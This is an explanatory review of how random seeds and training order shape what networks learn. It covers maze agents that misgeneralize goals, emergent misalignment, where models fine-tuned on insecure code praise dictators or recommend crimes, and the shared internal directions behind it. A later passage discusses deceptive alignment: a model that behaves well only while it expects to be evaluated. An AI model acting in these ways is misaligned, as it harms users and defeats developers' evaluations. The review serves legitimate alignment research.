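They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent picked up one object before the other. A trial with an invisible second object showed that an agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference and 50% as none. With 1,000 mazes, the sampling error of an agent's score is at most about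 1.6 points, so it can't explain large gaps between agents.

### What the agents could see

The first 100 agents trained on the yellow line, with the game's usual textured backgrounds. They differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and their training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then offered them the yellow gem and a line of another colour:

| Choice | Preference | Competence |
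|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference | Most agents kept it |
| Yellow gem or green line | Many preferred the line; others preferred the gem | Most agents kept it |
| Yellow gem or blue line | The agents preferred the gem | Some agents lost it |

With the green line, competent copies of one agent went after different objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can find the line with either grid and get the same reward.

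Suppose one agent relies on the red grid and another on the green grid, and both encounter a green line and a yellow gem. The first agent detects only the gem and goes to it. The second detects both objects, and in its grid the green line looks just like the line it trained on. An observer would conclude that one agent pursues colour and the other shape, although both may be following the same rule with different inputs.

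By this reasoning, the red line should have divided the agents as the green line did, but nearly all of them preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the difference, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three grids and can hide an object in one of them. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. The first agents' near-universal preference for the gem over the red line therefore seems to have depended on the background textures.

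In another test of the explanation, agents trained on black backgrounds chose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. An agent that prefers the green line probably relies on the green grid, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line that it can't see. The first preference predicted the second, but it explained only 56% of the variance between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

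Another experiment does not fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one grid, and they expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red grid, so the agents that chose the gem were presumably reacting to something else, perhaps the added green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not explain the result.

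### One agent in 512

The largest experiment used 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so the agents have more ways to solve the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Agent-439 was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem, which matched the training target's colour, to a yellow line, which matched its shape. Two other agents seemed to ignore blue, since they did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one. Another agent did worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour.

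Among 512 agents, some will show odd preferences by chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to chance. Agent-439's preference was too strong to explain that way, but one case is little evidence of how common such agents are.

Nearly all the agents learned to reach the training target quickly, and only one of the 512 combined high competence with a strong preference for the white gem. Preferences varied most when training had left two cues equally useful, as with the red and green lines. The seed could thus change what a competent agent pursued in a new situation. Whether the seed changed anything like a goal is less clear, because much of the variation came from what each agent could detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be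 too simple for an agent to learn meaningful generalizations.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Examples of code don't determine how a model should answer questions about other subjects, so training runs with different seeds could lead to different answers.

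Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this with 12 open models and two seeds for each. They fine-tuned every model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored than the secure one. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

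| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Only two of the 12 were therefore misaligned with both seeds, and a laboratory that tried one seed could have reached the wrong conclusion about three more. The results for those three differ less between seeds than this suggests, because the first seed also made them worse, but by a smaller amount.

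The second seed had the larger effect in all five models. If the two seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would have the larger effect in all five models in only one of 16 such experiments on average. One possible reason is that each seed sets the same order of training examples for every model and the second seed's order does more damage, but two seeds are too few to test this.

Misbehaviour also began at different points with different seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps, and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, when the runs had learned 97% and 75% of the coding task, respectively. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early, which on average kept 93% of what the models had learned. But a stopping point that is safe for one seed may be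 too late for another, so a developer would have to test each run separately.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found similar results with reinforcement learning in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They rewarded a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights for giving dangerous advice. Without any countermeasure, the model became almost completely misaligned on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The behaviour appeared at widely different points in training depending on the seed, so an average over seeds is misleading about any one run.

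O'Brien and colleagues also tried to keep the misbehaviour from spreading. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a marked context. They then rewarded dangerous advice inside that context and tested the models outside it. One mixture of documents worked with every seed. Every other mixture they tried failed with at least one seed, as did the simpler method of telling the model during training that it is a misaligned assistant. A countermeasure that works in one run may therefore fail in another.

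In a second version of the experiment, the model also earned rewards for following formatting instructions. That skill improved steadily in every run, while the misbehaviour differed from seed to seed. As in the maze, the runs were similarly competent but behaved differently outside the training setting.

Small experiments have trouble measuring such differences. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on either insecure code or the same code presented as teaching material. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and the others between 4.5% and 8.0%. The ranges overlap, and the insecure-code models had the lower range, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. With 400 answers per model, the sampling error of a 5% rate is at least one percentage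 point.

The margin of error is wide even with three seeds and a stronger effect. In another of Nadaf's experiments, models trained with three seeds gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. A second treatment with a true rate of 30% could not be told apart from this one. The interval also leaves out variation between seeds, because it comes from resampling the questions.

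Other results suggest that the seed has less influence on whether misalignment appears. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o with three seeds per dataset, and misalignment appeared after training on bad advice in many fields but not after training on good advice in the same fields. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) changed the learning schedule to push fine-tuning towards a different solution, but found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and was better aligned on other questions.

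### Do misaligned models share one internal direction?

If misaligned models all worked the same way internally, researchers could study one and apply what they learned to the rest. To look for a common mechanism, they average a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

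Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar directions, mostly with a similarity above 0.8, and that removing the direction taken from one model reduced misbehaviour in another. They called this a convergent representation.

Two later studies support them. Nadaf compared three published models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Fine-tuning had moved their internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used the same three kinds of advice with a smaller Qwen model and looked for the attention heads that contribute most to the misaligned direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three were among the top five in all three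 models, which would almost never happen by chance. In a test on only nine questions, replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the direction is general. They point out that the advice datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. They added datasets in other formats, including insecure code, and rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content:

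| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

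Removing a direction taken from a different model could make misalignment worse. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

The two sides largely agree on the facts. Li and colleagues also find high similarity when the datasets have the same format, as the three advice datasets in the supporting studies do. The two sides disagree about how far the convergence extends. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour to questions that the original model already represents similarly to the training examples. The further a question was from those examples in the original model's representations, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over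 12 combinations of model and dataset.

The main weakness of this evidence for studying path dependence is that it compares datasets more than seeds. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, trained one model on each dataset. If models trained on different data converge, models that differ only in their seed probably would too, since changing the data is normally the bigger change. But the low similarities that Li and colleagues found don't show that different seeds lead to different directions, because the data also differed.

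The models in each comparison also started from the same pretrained weights, which may explain much of their agreement. Nadaf found related directions in the Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning by having it read the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed a broader ability to speak as a reckless person. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned in pretraining. Testing whether separate pretraining runs learn the same thing would be harder because their units have no common order, so plain cosine similarity can't be used to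 compare their directions.

### Repeated post-training and the values it produces

Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns a language model into an assistant. No published study appears to have repeated a model's whole post-training with many seeds and compared the values of the resulting assistants. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

The study closest to this subject is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States chose different answers, and used reworded versions as training data, varying the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100%. They then measured how often a model sided with the Democratic majority, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means it favoured neither party.

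The models tended to exaggerate the partisan imbalance in their data. With 40% Democratic examples, one Llama model scored 0.26, and with 60% it scored 0.72. Switching a fifth of the examples from one party's answers to the other's therefore changed which party's answers the model favored.

The order of training also mattered. All the models began with supervised fine-tuning, in which they copy example answers. Some then went through both preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The models exaggerated the balance of the data least when reinforcement learning came last, and strongly when preference optimization came last.

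Two models could also reach the same preference by different routes and differ in how easily a prompt could override it. Among the Llama models that were trained in two stages and ended up favouring Republicans, a prompt designed to override their answers changed 2% of them if the model had favoured Republicans since the first stage, and 10% if it had been neutral after the first stage. This is path dependence in the broader sense meant by the commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, because models that ended on the same side still differed depending on their training history.

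These comparisons vary the data and the training route rather than the seed. The training data also contained explicit answers to opinion questions, and these answers largely determined what the models learned. In the maze, by contrast, seeds mattered most when the data left the choice open. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the experiments measured values with multiple-choice questions, which are a narrow measure.

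Some studies of other dispositions did vary the seed, with mixed results. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to believe that they were worthless or that they were worthy, and counted how often they stated needs of their own. The "worthless" models did so 12.5 to 15.3 points less often in three seeds of a Llama model and one run of a Qwen model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found less agreement between seeds in a test of human-like reasoning errors, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Three copies fine-tuned on the same instructions varied moderately, and for some errors one seed scored near zero and another much higher. Averaging over the seeds gave a stable pattern.

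The post-training route can matter even when the starting model is the same. According to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), released models that were post-trained from the same base by different routes gave in to users on different questions. The routes differed in methods and data, so the study can't show what changing only the seed would do.

The pretraining seed may matter more than anything that happens afterwards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found, across 150 models, that repeating only the post-training left the pattern of refused requests almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.984), while repeating the pretraining changed it more (0.811). Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also agreed less often when their pretraining seeds differed. If values follow the same pattern, a study that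 repeated only the post-training would underestimate how much they can vary.

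## What variation between runs can and cannot show about path dependence

In most experiments so far, researchers change a seed, train again and measure how much the results vary. Path dependence concerns whether early events in a run still affect how it ends, and it can be low even when results vary widely between runs, or high when they vary little.

### Four combinations

Training can be pictured simply as a ball rolling over hills. The height of the ground is the loss, and the ball's position $x$ is a single number that represents the weights.

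If there is only one valley, every ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so the runs end up the same and the path makes no difference. If the ground also shakes constantly, the balls keep jittering around the bottom, and the runs differ at any given moment. The path still makes no difference, because a ball's position long ago doesn't help predict its position now.

The loss $\tfrac14(x^2-1)^2$ has two valleys, at −1 and 1, separated by a ridge at 0. If balls start at random on both sides of the ridge, each rolls into the valley on its own side, so the runs differ and the path matters. If every ball starts near 0.1, they all end at 1 and the runs agree. The path still matters in this case, because an early push of −0.2 would have sent any of them over the ridge and permanently down to −1.

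Each combination has a counterpart among real or proposed accounts of training:

| | The path hardly matters | The path matters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs agree | Linear models, which reach the same lowest point from any start | Yang and Park's models that learned some relations late, all of which failed a test that some other models passed |
| Runs differ | Training that picks at random among the solutions that fit | BERT copies that fall into two groups during fine-tuning |

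### Training as a random draw

Suppose someone trained networks without gradients, by drawing random weights repeatedly until a network got every training example right. Two such networks would usually differ, but path dependence could not explain the difference, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether ordinary training gives the same results as this procedure.

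In their main experiment, a network learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits from 10,000 images. They tested it on 100 more and treated its list of 100 answers as the function it had learned. About 10³⁰ such lists are possible. They trained the network a million times, stopping each run when it made no training errors, and counted how often each list came up. They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting the same list $f$ by random drawing,

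$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for any $f$ that fits the training set $S$. Here $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit the whole training set. That chance is far too small for anyone to wait for a success, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely approximates a very wide network with random weights.

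The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average list has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. A few tens of lists made up 90% of the results under either method. The trained networks were wrong on 1.88% of test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the random draws. The two probabilities also agreed, though less closely in some cases, for other network designs, film reviews and several optimizers. The smaller differences that remained depended on settings such as batch size.

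This makes it plausible that runs differ as random draws do, but it does not show that a run's outcome is independent of its history. A list's frequency is an average over all starting weights, and Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of how many starting weights lead to that list. Suppose three-quarters of the balls start on the left of the ridge, and the left valley also contains three-quarters of the low ground. Then 75% of the balls would land on the left, as would 75% of low points picked at random, even though each ball's starting side determines where it ends up.

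Hubinger cited this work in a talk as evidence for low path dependence. It is better evidence for one part of that idea, a closed-form inductive bias, because it suggests that someone could work out which solutions are likely without following the order of learning. The test is also coarse, since it counts two networks as the same if they agree on 100 ordinary images, even if they would differ on unfamiliar ones.

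Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the strong version, that training samples networks exactly as Bayesian statistics would, "likely false" for real networks. It holds in principle if training adds suitable noise to every step, but only after an unrealistically long time. They endorse a weaker version, in which the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's size, meaning the probability that random starting weights would land in it. They estimate that random starting weights have a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of producing a network that predicts almost exactly like the Pythia model with 31 million weights.

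Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that a run settles into a Bayesian distribution modified to account for which places the run can reach. If so, both pictures could be right at different scales. A run might move at random within one region, while its early steps determine which region. The forked copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, which stay connected if they fork late enough, would fit this account.

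There is also a theoretical reason not to treat good generalization as a sign that the path matters. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, can explain the data. They prove that a random large network, $W$ wide and $D$ deep, then gives a wrong prediction on a share of new inputs that is at most about

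$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The reason is that a small solution can sit inside a large network in an enormous number of ways, so solutions that generalize well take up most of the space. No one could carry out this drawing procedure for a real network, and the theorem doesn't describe what gradient descent does. It does show that a network can generalize well without any help from the order in which it learned things.

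### Agreement that more seeds cannot break

A new seed changes the order of the training data, but in practice repeated runs test only orders that are statistically alike. Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of them cats. In a random shuffle, the first 1,000 photographs contain about 10% cats, give or take one percentage point. The chance that a shuffle puts every cat first is about one in 10^7057. Researchers could not feasibly run enough seeds to learn what happens to a network that sees all the cats first, but they could find out by sorting the files.

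Developers deliberately put general text before specialised text, and supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A hundred runs with different seeds would all share that order, so their agreement would not show that the order made no difference.

Yang and Park's artificial world is a qualified example. All 25 runs that met some relations late failed the mixed test, but so did 78% of ordinary runs. If the 25 runs were independent, the chance of all of them failing at that ordinary rate would be 0.2%. If they came from just five pretrained models whose fine-tuned copies tend to get similar results, the chance would be about 28%.

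Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared pairs of networks that had different training histories and then trained towards the same objective on handwritten digits. Of 20 pairs, 16 met a preset standard for matching behaviour. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3.1% of their predictions, and their representations differed in a way that reflected their histories. In another five pairs, 50,000 further updates did not erase the difference in representations, though the gap in accuracy was only 0.18 points. Summers and Dinneen's digit classifiers disagreed on 0.56% of images when only the seeds differed. The two experiments used different networks, so the contrast is only suggestive, and all of Mutlu's results come from variants of one easy task.

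Random starting weights have the same limitation as random shuffles. Individual weights differ from seed to seed, but their overall size hardly changes. With a million independent weights, the length of the weight vector varies by less than 0.1%. Training a thousand copies at one initial scale would therefore not reveal the large effect of scale that Das and colleagues found under plain gradient descent.

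The commenter whose toy network showed a lasting effect from an early penalty on large weights gave a numerical example of this in the discussion of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same outcome, reaching the rare outcome takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. He argued that a simple intervention can easily supply 50 bits. Whether to call such a process path-dependent is partly a matter of definition, but the commenter's version is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether early corrections will last, because a correction is a deliberate change to the path.

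### Why wider networks vary less

Theory gives a reason to expect large networks to agree with one another. In one standard way of setting up a network, its output is roughly an average over its hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(x)$$

where $N$ is the width and $\phi_i(x)$ is the contribution of unit $i$. In very wide networks the units behave like independent draws from one distribution, even while they learn. The variance of the average is then $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one unit's contribution. A network four times as wide varies half as much, as measured by the standard deviation, and in the limit of infinite width every seed gives the same function.

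Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide real networks must be to approach this limit. They trained image classifiers and language models at many widths and compared their loss, predictions on individual inputs and internal activity. On a set of five million small images, networks 128 channels wide behaved almost like the widest ones for a full pass through the data. ImageNet needed a width of about 512, and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000. The variance between seeds fell in inverse proportion to width, as the theory predicts.

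On ImageNet and text, however, narrower networks drifted away from wider ones as training went on, so staying close to the infinite-width limit for longer required more width. When training repeated the same images many times, differences on the training data persisted even at the largest widths. Vyas and colleagues also found that averaging many narrow networks removes the variation between seeds but does not produce the function that a single wide network learns. They caution that they held training time fixed and make no claim about what happens when width and training time increase together, as they have in the largest models.

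Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger Pythia models converged faster across seeds, as expected. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that larger reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed less. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is very different from the conditions in the theory, where data are plentiful and the network never sees the same example twice.

Even perfect agreement in the limit of large width would not amount to path independence. Greater width removes the chance differences between starting weights, but not the effect of the learning rate, the order of the data or an early intervention. Vyas and colleagues observed that, early in training, particular batches caused the same small jumps in loss in networks of different widths. These networks agreed because they followed the same path. In the picture of the two valleys, greater width brings the starting positions closer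 to 0.1, so all the balls end at 1, but the ridge and the other valley remain in place.

### How much the state at step t decides

Forking gives a sharper test than comparing finished runs. Choose a behaviour that can be scored, such as accuracy on HANS, and call the final score $Y$. Train several runs of one recipe to step $t$ and save the full state $X_t$ of each, including the optimizer's internal values. Then finish every run several times from its saved state, with fresh randomness each time. The law of total variance splits the spread of the final scores into two parts:

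$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_t]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_t)\big]$$

The left-hand part is the variance between the average outcomes of different saved states. The right-hand part is the variance among copies that continued from the same state. The share of the variation that the state at step $t$ explains is

$$R(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

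This share can only rise as $t$ increases, and it reaches 1 at the end of training. If it is high after a few percent of training, the early steps largely decide the outcome. If it stays near zero until shortly before the end, the steps before that point have little effect on the outcome.

As an invented example, suppose four runs fork after a tenth of training and each saved state continues three times:

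| Saved state | Final scores of the three copies (%) | Average | Variance among the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 8, 14, 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Run B | 27, 30, 33 | 30 | 9 |
| Run C | 20, 20, 26 | 22 | 12 |
| Run D | 39, 39, 42 | 40 | 3 |

The variance among copies of the same state averages 9. The variance of the four state averages is 141.3, but part of this is noise, because an average of three copies still fluctuates. Subtracting 9/3 = 3 leaves a variance of 138.3 between states. The total variance is 138.3 + 9 = 147.3, so differences between states account for 138.3/147.3, or 94%, of it. An ordinary seed experiment would have shown only that the scores ranged from 8 to 42. The forks also show that the first tenth of training determined nearly all of the variation in scores.

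The ball on shaking ground gives the opposite result. If each step removes 1% of the ball's distance from the bottom and adds a little noise, its position 100 steps before the end explains 13% (0.99²⁰⁰) of the final variance, and its position 500 steps before the end explains 0.004%.

Some earlier results are special cases of this test. In Dodge and colleagues' grid for the paraphrase task, the starting weights alone explained about 10% of the variance, which is the share at step 0. In Yang and Park's random sample, the pretraining run explained 73.6%, which is the share at the start of fine-tuning.

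*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the law of total variance to separate the variance caused by the choice of training examples from the variance caused by randomness in optimization. The closest experiment to the test described here is in Truong's *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). Truong trained small transformers on modular addition and continued training from each saved checkpoint three times. Each continuation was paired with a run that used the same batches but tripled the penalty on large weights for 200 steps. Truong measured how much this temporary increase changed the test loss. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints explained 93% of the variation in the effect, and this share fell as more steps passed.

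That result shows such an experiment can work, but it does not measure path dependence. Truong scored the reaction shortly after a disturbance, whereas $R(t)$ concerns final behaviour. The checkpoints also differed in their weight-decay setting and in how far training had progressed, while $R(t)$ compares runs of one recipe at the same step.

Truong also tried to predict the response from measurements of the network. Fifteen descriptors of the weights, representations and gradients helped to place a checkpoint relative to others in its own run, but did not clearly help to find checkpoints in other runs that would respond similarly. The descriptors improved these matches by 16.1%, but 30% of the placebo tests, in which Truong shuffled the descriptors' additional information between runs, did at least as well. A measurement that tracks one run may therefore not help to predict the outcome of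 another.

If every run ends with the same score, both variances are zero and the variance share is undefined. An experimenter then has to widen the set of histories, for instance by giving half the runs an early penalty or a different order of topics. If the balls start at 0.1 in a landscape with two valleys, pushing half of them over the ridge produces final positions of −1 and 1, and the state just after the push explains all the variance. The share also doesn't measure the size of the spread, so a state can explain 94% of a spread too small to matter.

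### How many runs it takes

If an outcome occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Ten runs miss an outcome with a frequency of 10% about 35% of the time:

| How often the outcome occurs | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 299 |
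| 1 in 512 | 98% | 1,533 |

The bottom row uses the rate Ramanauskas and Şimşek observed, one odd agent among 512. Even if that is the true rate, a repeat of their experiment would have a 37% chance of finding no such agent. The true rate is also uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than spotting an outcome. If a change to the training cuts the frequency of a bad outcome from 10% to 5%, an experimenter needs about 430 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Forking experiments also need many separate runs, because copies of the same state don't show how states differ. For bell-shaped outcomes, an estimate of the variance between runs based on four runs has a standard error of about 80% of the variance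 itself, and with 25 runs this is still almost 30%, so the 94% in the invented example would be a rough figure.

According to *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), the variance between runs can spike at certain training set sizes rather than fall smoothly as the set grows. At those sizes, the score from a single run is less reliable even though the network has more data. An estimate of the variance at one size may therefore not hold at another.

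### From test behaviour to learned objectives

Agreement or disagreement between runs on the chosen tests is weaker evidence about their learned goals than about their behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each of their 512 agents 11 pairs of objects to choose between. Two agents that made the same 11 choices could still choose differently on a twelfth pair. Agents that made different choices may have had the same goal and differed only in which colours they could detect.

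More tests rule out some possibilities but cannot rule out all of them. A model that behaves well because it values good behaviour and a model that behaves well only while it expects evaluation could give identical answers to every test that both recognise as a test. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, concludes that nobody can tell from behaviour alone how likely the second kind of model is. Estimating that requires some understanding of training's inductive bias, meaning which of the well-behaved models it tends to produce. Seed experiments could help with this if they used tests on which the candidate goals lead to different actions. Repeating the run does not help to distinguish goals that no available test can separate.

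A developer usually trains its largest model once. If $Y$ is 1 for a wrong goal and 0 for a right one, that run gives at most one value of $Y$. This matters less for the model itself, because the developer can directly test the weights it releases. It matters more when someone applies a conclusion from one training process or moment to another, such as from small models trained many times to a large one trained once, from last month's model to its retrained successor, or from a checkpoint to the finished model.

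The variance share applies to checkpoints. Suppose that 90% of continuations from half of the saved states at step $t$ end with the wrong goal, and 10% of continuations from the other half do. Half of all runs then end with the wrong goal, so the total variance of $Y$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average outcome for each state is 0.9 or 0.1, which is 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between states is 0.4² = 0.16. The share is 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%. An inspector who could perfectly identify the two kinds of state at step $t$ would still mispredict the finished model's goal 10% of the time.

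Forking a single large run late in training would take comparatively little computation. Ten continuations from the 90% mark use about as much as one full run. They would show how much the final tenth of training can still change the model, which is worth knowing before relying on a late inspection. But all ten start from the same state, so they can't reveal $R(t)$. If they all ended alike, the early part of this run might have settled the outcome, or every run of the recipe might end the same way. Telling these apart requires a second run from the beginning.

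### What it takes to show low path dependence

In the discussion of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one commenter argued that high path dependence is much easier to establish than low. Runs that behave differently are enough to show that a process is path-dependent, and he pointed to fine-tuned language models and reinforcement learning as examples. Showing low path dependence would require proving that two models are practically equivalent on practically all inputs. Because their weights will differ, the comparison would have to use a more abstract description of what the models do. He concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of low path dependence for any existing training process.

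Most of the results in the preceding sections fit this asymmetry. For example, runs that agreed on MNLI differed widely on HANS. But the argument overstates the evidence for high path dependence and slightly understates the evidence for low path dependence. Differences between runs don't by themselves show path dependence, because a process that draws at random, or one whose last few batches keep shifting the weights, also produces them. Showing that the path is responsible requires a fork, a changed order or an early intervention with a lasting effect. As for low path dependence, researchers can fully check whether runs agree in some cases. They can compare two modular-addition networks on every possible input, and linear models need no check because the outcome is mathematically guaranteed. For a language model, researchers can hope at most to show equivalence on a stated kind of input,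 within a stated margin, but that would be enough for many purposes.

Replication is strong evidence of low path dependence only for the quantities that replicate. Another commenter cited it as strong evidence more generally, and was ready to bet that most current architectures have "basically no path dependence". A third suggested low path dependence for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours, which fits the experiments better. The Pythia seeds, for example, reached similar scores but often chose different answers.

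The commenter who raised the asymmetry also objected to the post's question of whether we live in a high or a low path-dependence "world". They argued that path dependence is a property of each training process, since some are path-dependent and others may not be. Another participant agreed and called this an important point for intervention, since developers can choose the process. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models*, another forum post, suggests as a vague suspicion that some aspects of a model's behaviour will be quite path-dependent and others much less so.

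The experiments support this objection. Das and colleagues could make the same network's results depend more or less on the scale of its starting weights by changing the training recipe. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, cut the gap between networks started at different scales from 22.8 to 10.9 points with batches of 16 images, but barely helped with batches of 128. Adam removed most of the effect of scale, but still left a gap of 1.6 points with batches of 16 and 5.3 with batches of 256. They conclude that this kind of dependence is a property of the whole training procedure, not of the optimizer.

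Studies disagree about where variation comes from, possibly for the same reason. Jordan lists earlier work that found starting weights more important than data order, work that found the opposite, and work that found training so sensitive that any source of randomness was enough to cause the variation. When he repeated Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment, the result depended on how long he trained.

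If path dependence is a property of the training process, developers can design for more or less of it, and their aims can conflict. A recipe that preserves the effects of early training helps early corrections last, but makes it harder for different laboratories to get the same model. Das and colleagues found that the regularizers that improved their networks' accuracy also erased the scale of the starting weights. Their result covers only that scale. If it also holds for early corrections, a developer who tunes a recipe for accuracy will unintentionally make those corrections fade sooner.
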